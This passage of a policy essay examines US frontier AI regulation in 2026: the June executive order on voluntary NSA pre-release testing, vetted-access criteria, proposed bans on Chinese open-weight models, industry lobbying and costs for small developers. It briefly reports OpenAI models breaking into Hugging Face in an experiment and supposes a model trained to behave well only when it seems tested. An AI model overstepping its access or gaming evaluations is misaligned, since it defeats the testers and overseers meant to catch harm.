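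Tests at release also don't cover what happens earlier. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal experiment, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have prevented it. Testers also look for harm, so they have no reason to notice when a developer restricts a useful model too much. A government could reduce that problem by asking testers to report when a restriction no longer prevents much harm, for instance because equally capable open models are available.

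### The June executive order

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up voluntary pre-release testing. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. But ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

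The 30 days needn't delay a launch if the developer uses them to finish its own tests. If they do, the delay equals about a third of the 13 weeks that open models took, on average, to match the best closed model in early 2025. Competing developers therefore have a strong reason to keep the period short.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the programme. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that they met the deadline but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Executives from more than ten companies went to the White House on 4 August to review it. More than a month later, the public still couldn't read it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

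Some details of the White House's AI vetting plan came out through the companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out open models. A Chinese business-news report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), added that Trump's advisers told the companies they would not, for now, start voluntary safety tests of open-weight models.

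This exemption spares the releases that bring the most uncaptured benefit, but nobody can reverse those releases. Officials may have reasoned that Moonshot and DeepSeek wouldn't volunteer for tests by the NSA. But American developers might have volunteered, and Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after the White House meeting. The order's tests also cover only hacking, not biology, where defenders need the most time.

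The programme also may not be truly voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, said that companies could not realistically refuse if the White House decided that a model threatened national security. Five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its criteria and the basis for its restrictions on Anthropic. If officials can act without published criteria, developers can't tell in advance which safeguards would be enough.

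The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper recommends independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

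### Published criteria for vetted access

Vetted access can reduce misuse without cutting off every defender, but someone has to decide who qualifies. The June order asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to advanced models where appropriate. But it doesn't define a trusted partner, and the Federation of American Scientists found no public criteria for becoming one. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to consult the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

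Criteria based on an applicant's function would help a volunteer who maintains widely used software but buys little from any AI company. They would also make it harder for a developer to favour its best customers and call the choice a safety measure. A programme would need deadlines for decisions and a way to appeal to work well, because an unexplained delay can shut out an applicant as effectively as a refusal.

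Wider admission can let in more attackers as well as more defenders. In an earlier example, each defender gained $2,000 from an answer and each attacker caused $50,000 of harm, so looser criteria would be worthwhile if they admitted more than 25 additional defenders for each additional attacker. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the ratio would have to be far higher. Attackers can also learn what to fake from published criteria, so the programme should keep some of its checks private. It could still publish what kinds of organisation qualify and how many it has rejected.

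These programmes can't help people who wouldn't qualify as defenders under any reasonable criteria. A student who wants to learn security research, for example, may have no employer, publications or track record. Such people may benefit more from a slightly weaker open model than from the right to apply for a better closed one.

### Barring Chinese models

The Republican chairs of two House committees proposed restricting users, not developers, in a report published on 20 November 2026 and described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. The chairs point to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which have adopted Chinese models, and warn that removing the models later would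 take years.

The proposal would do little about misuse by criminals, as Amodei said of a broader ban. It is meant to prevent harm to users and to anyone who depends on their systems. Running a model on an American server keeps data away from China, but it doesn't reveal whether the model behaves badly in particular circumstances. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write insecure code when a prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike didn't show that anyone had intended this, but insecure code could harm a power company whether or not it was intended.

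A private company has some reason to avoid such a model because it would pay for many of its own losses, but it has less reason to consider what a failure would cost everyone else. If a power cut would cost a utility 20 million and its customers 500 million, the utility will spend too little on checking its software. This is a good reason for special rules on infrastructure, but a much weaker reason to bar a contractor from using a Chinese model to summarise its meeting notes.

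The cost depends on how the government defines contract work. A company could keep using Chinese models elsewhere if the ban covered only products it delivers to the government. If it has to remove them from all its systems, a small federal contract could force it to pay more for everything it does with AI. Developers of rival models would gain from this, including American companies that publish weights, such as Meta and Nvidia.

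A rule based on testing would be more precise than one based on nationality. It could also catch an insecure American model or a renamed copy of a Chinese one. But testers can't examine every possible prompt, and a developer could train a model to behave well whenever it seemed to be under test. For a few critical systems, officials might reasonably reject a supplier they distrust even if its model passes. Having more American open models, as the chairs urge, would make that easier, although new models would take time to develop.

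### Lobbying for the right rules

AI companies often support the rules that suit their business. OpenAI wants a federal standard that replaces state laws, according to 高. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, hopes several large states will first pass similar laws that Congress can turn into a national rule. Google wants an industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary safety audits. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is as strong. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models, so their business model can't explain their disagreement over state laws.

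The June order changed after industry objections. Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but delayed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, compares the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The May draft let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allowed 30, which PBS reported was shorter than some in the industry had expected. The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but Trump also said publicly that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

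Openness can be a useful argument for a company that doesn't intend to stay open. In 2023 the French developer Mistral, then known for its open models, lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, with support from the French government. Legislators reached a deal that December with lighter duties for open-source models. Two months later, Mistral launched its best model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. It may have needed the income to keep training open models, but legislators then had less reason to expect a company that releases open models to keep doing so.

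Companies and their executives also spend money on elections. The political group Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules.

The people who gain or lose most from an access decision are often missing from these arguments. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule would bring one developer $30 million and cost ten million users $5 each. The developer could profitably spend millions lobbying for it, but no user would spend more than $5 to stop it, although together they would lose $50 million. Fraud victims have the same difficulty, and most future victims don't know they will be victims. Lobbying therefore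 tends to leave out both the benefits that developers don't capture and the misuse costs that they don't bear, which are the reasons for having a rule.

### Fixed costs and small developers

The fixed cost of mandatory testing can drive small developers out of the market, and the large ones that remain can then charge more.

Rules that make it more expensive to enter the market may also lead an incumbent to make its model less open. Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to a rival that has to pay to enter. In their main example, the incumbent can make entry unprofitable by restricting openness if entry costs between about 2.8 and 7. Suppose entry costs 2 and a new rule raises that to 3. With k = 0.1, the incumbent would have opened its model fully before the rule and let the deployer move to the rival. After the rule, it cuts openness to 0.07, keeps the rival out and charges 2.5 in both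 periods. Welfare falls from about 152 to about 25. A full-openness mandate would then bring the rival back and raise welfare to about 151, so a mandate that causes a small loss in one market can reverse a large loss in another.

Secrecy adds to the fixed cost, because developers have to learn the rules before they can follow them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its framework. The exemption for open models limits the immediate damage, but if the government later extends the tests to them, the large companies will have had months to prepare.

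Some laws exempt small companies, as California's SB 53 does by applying its strictest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares startups paperwork, but criminals can do as much damage with a startup's weights as with a large company's. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the danger better, and most small developers would still fall below it. The government could pay for testing by the small developers above it, since the tests mostly protect people who aren't the developer's customers.
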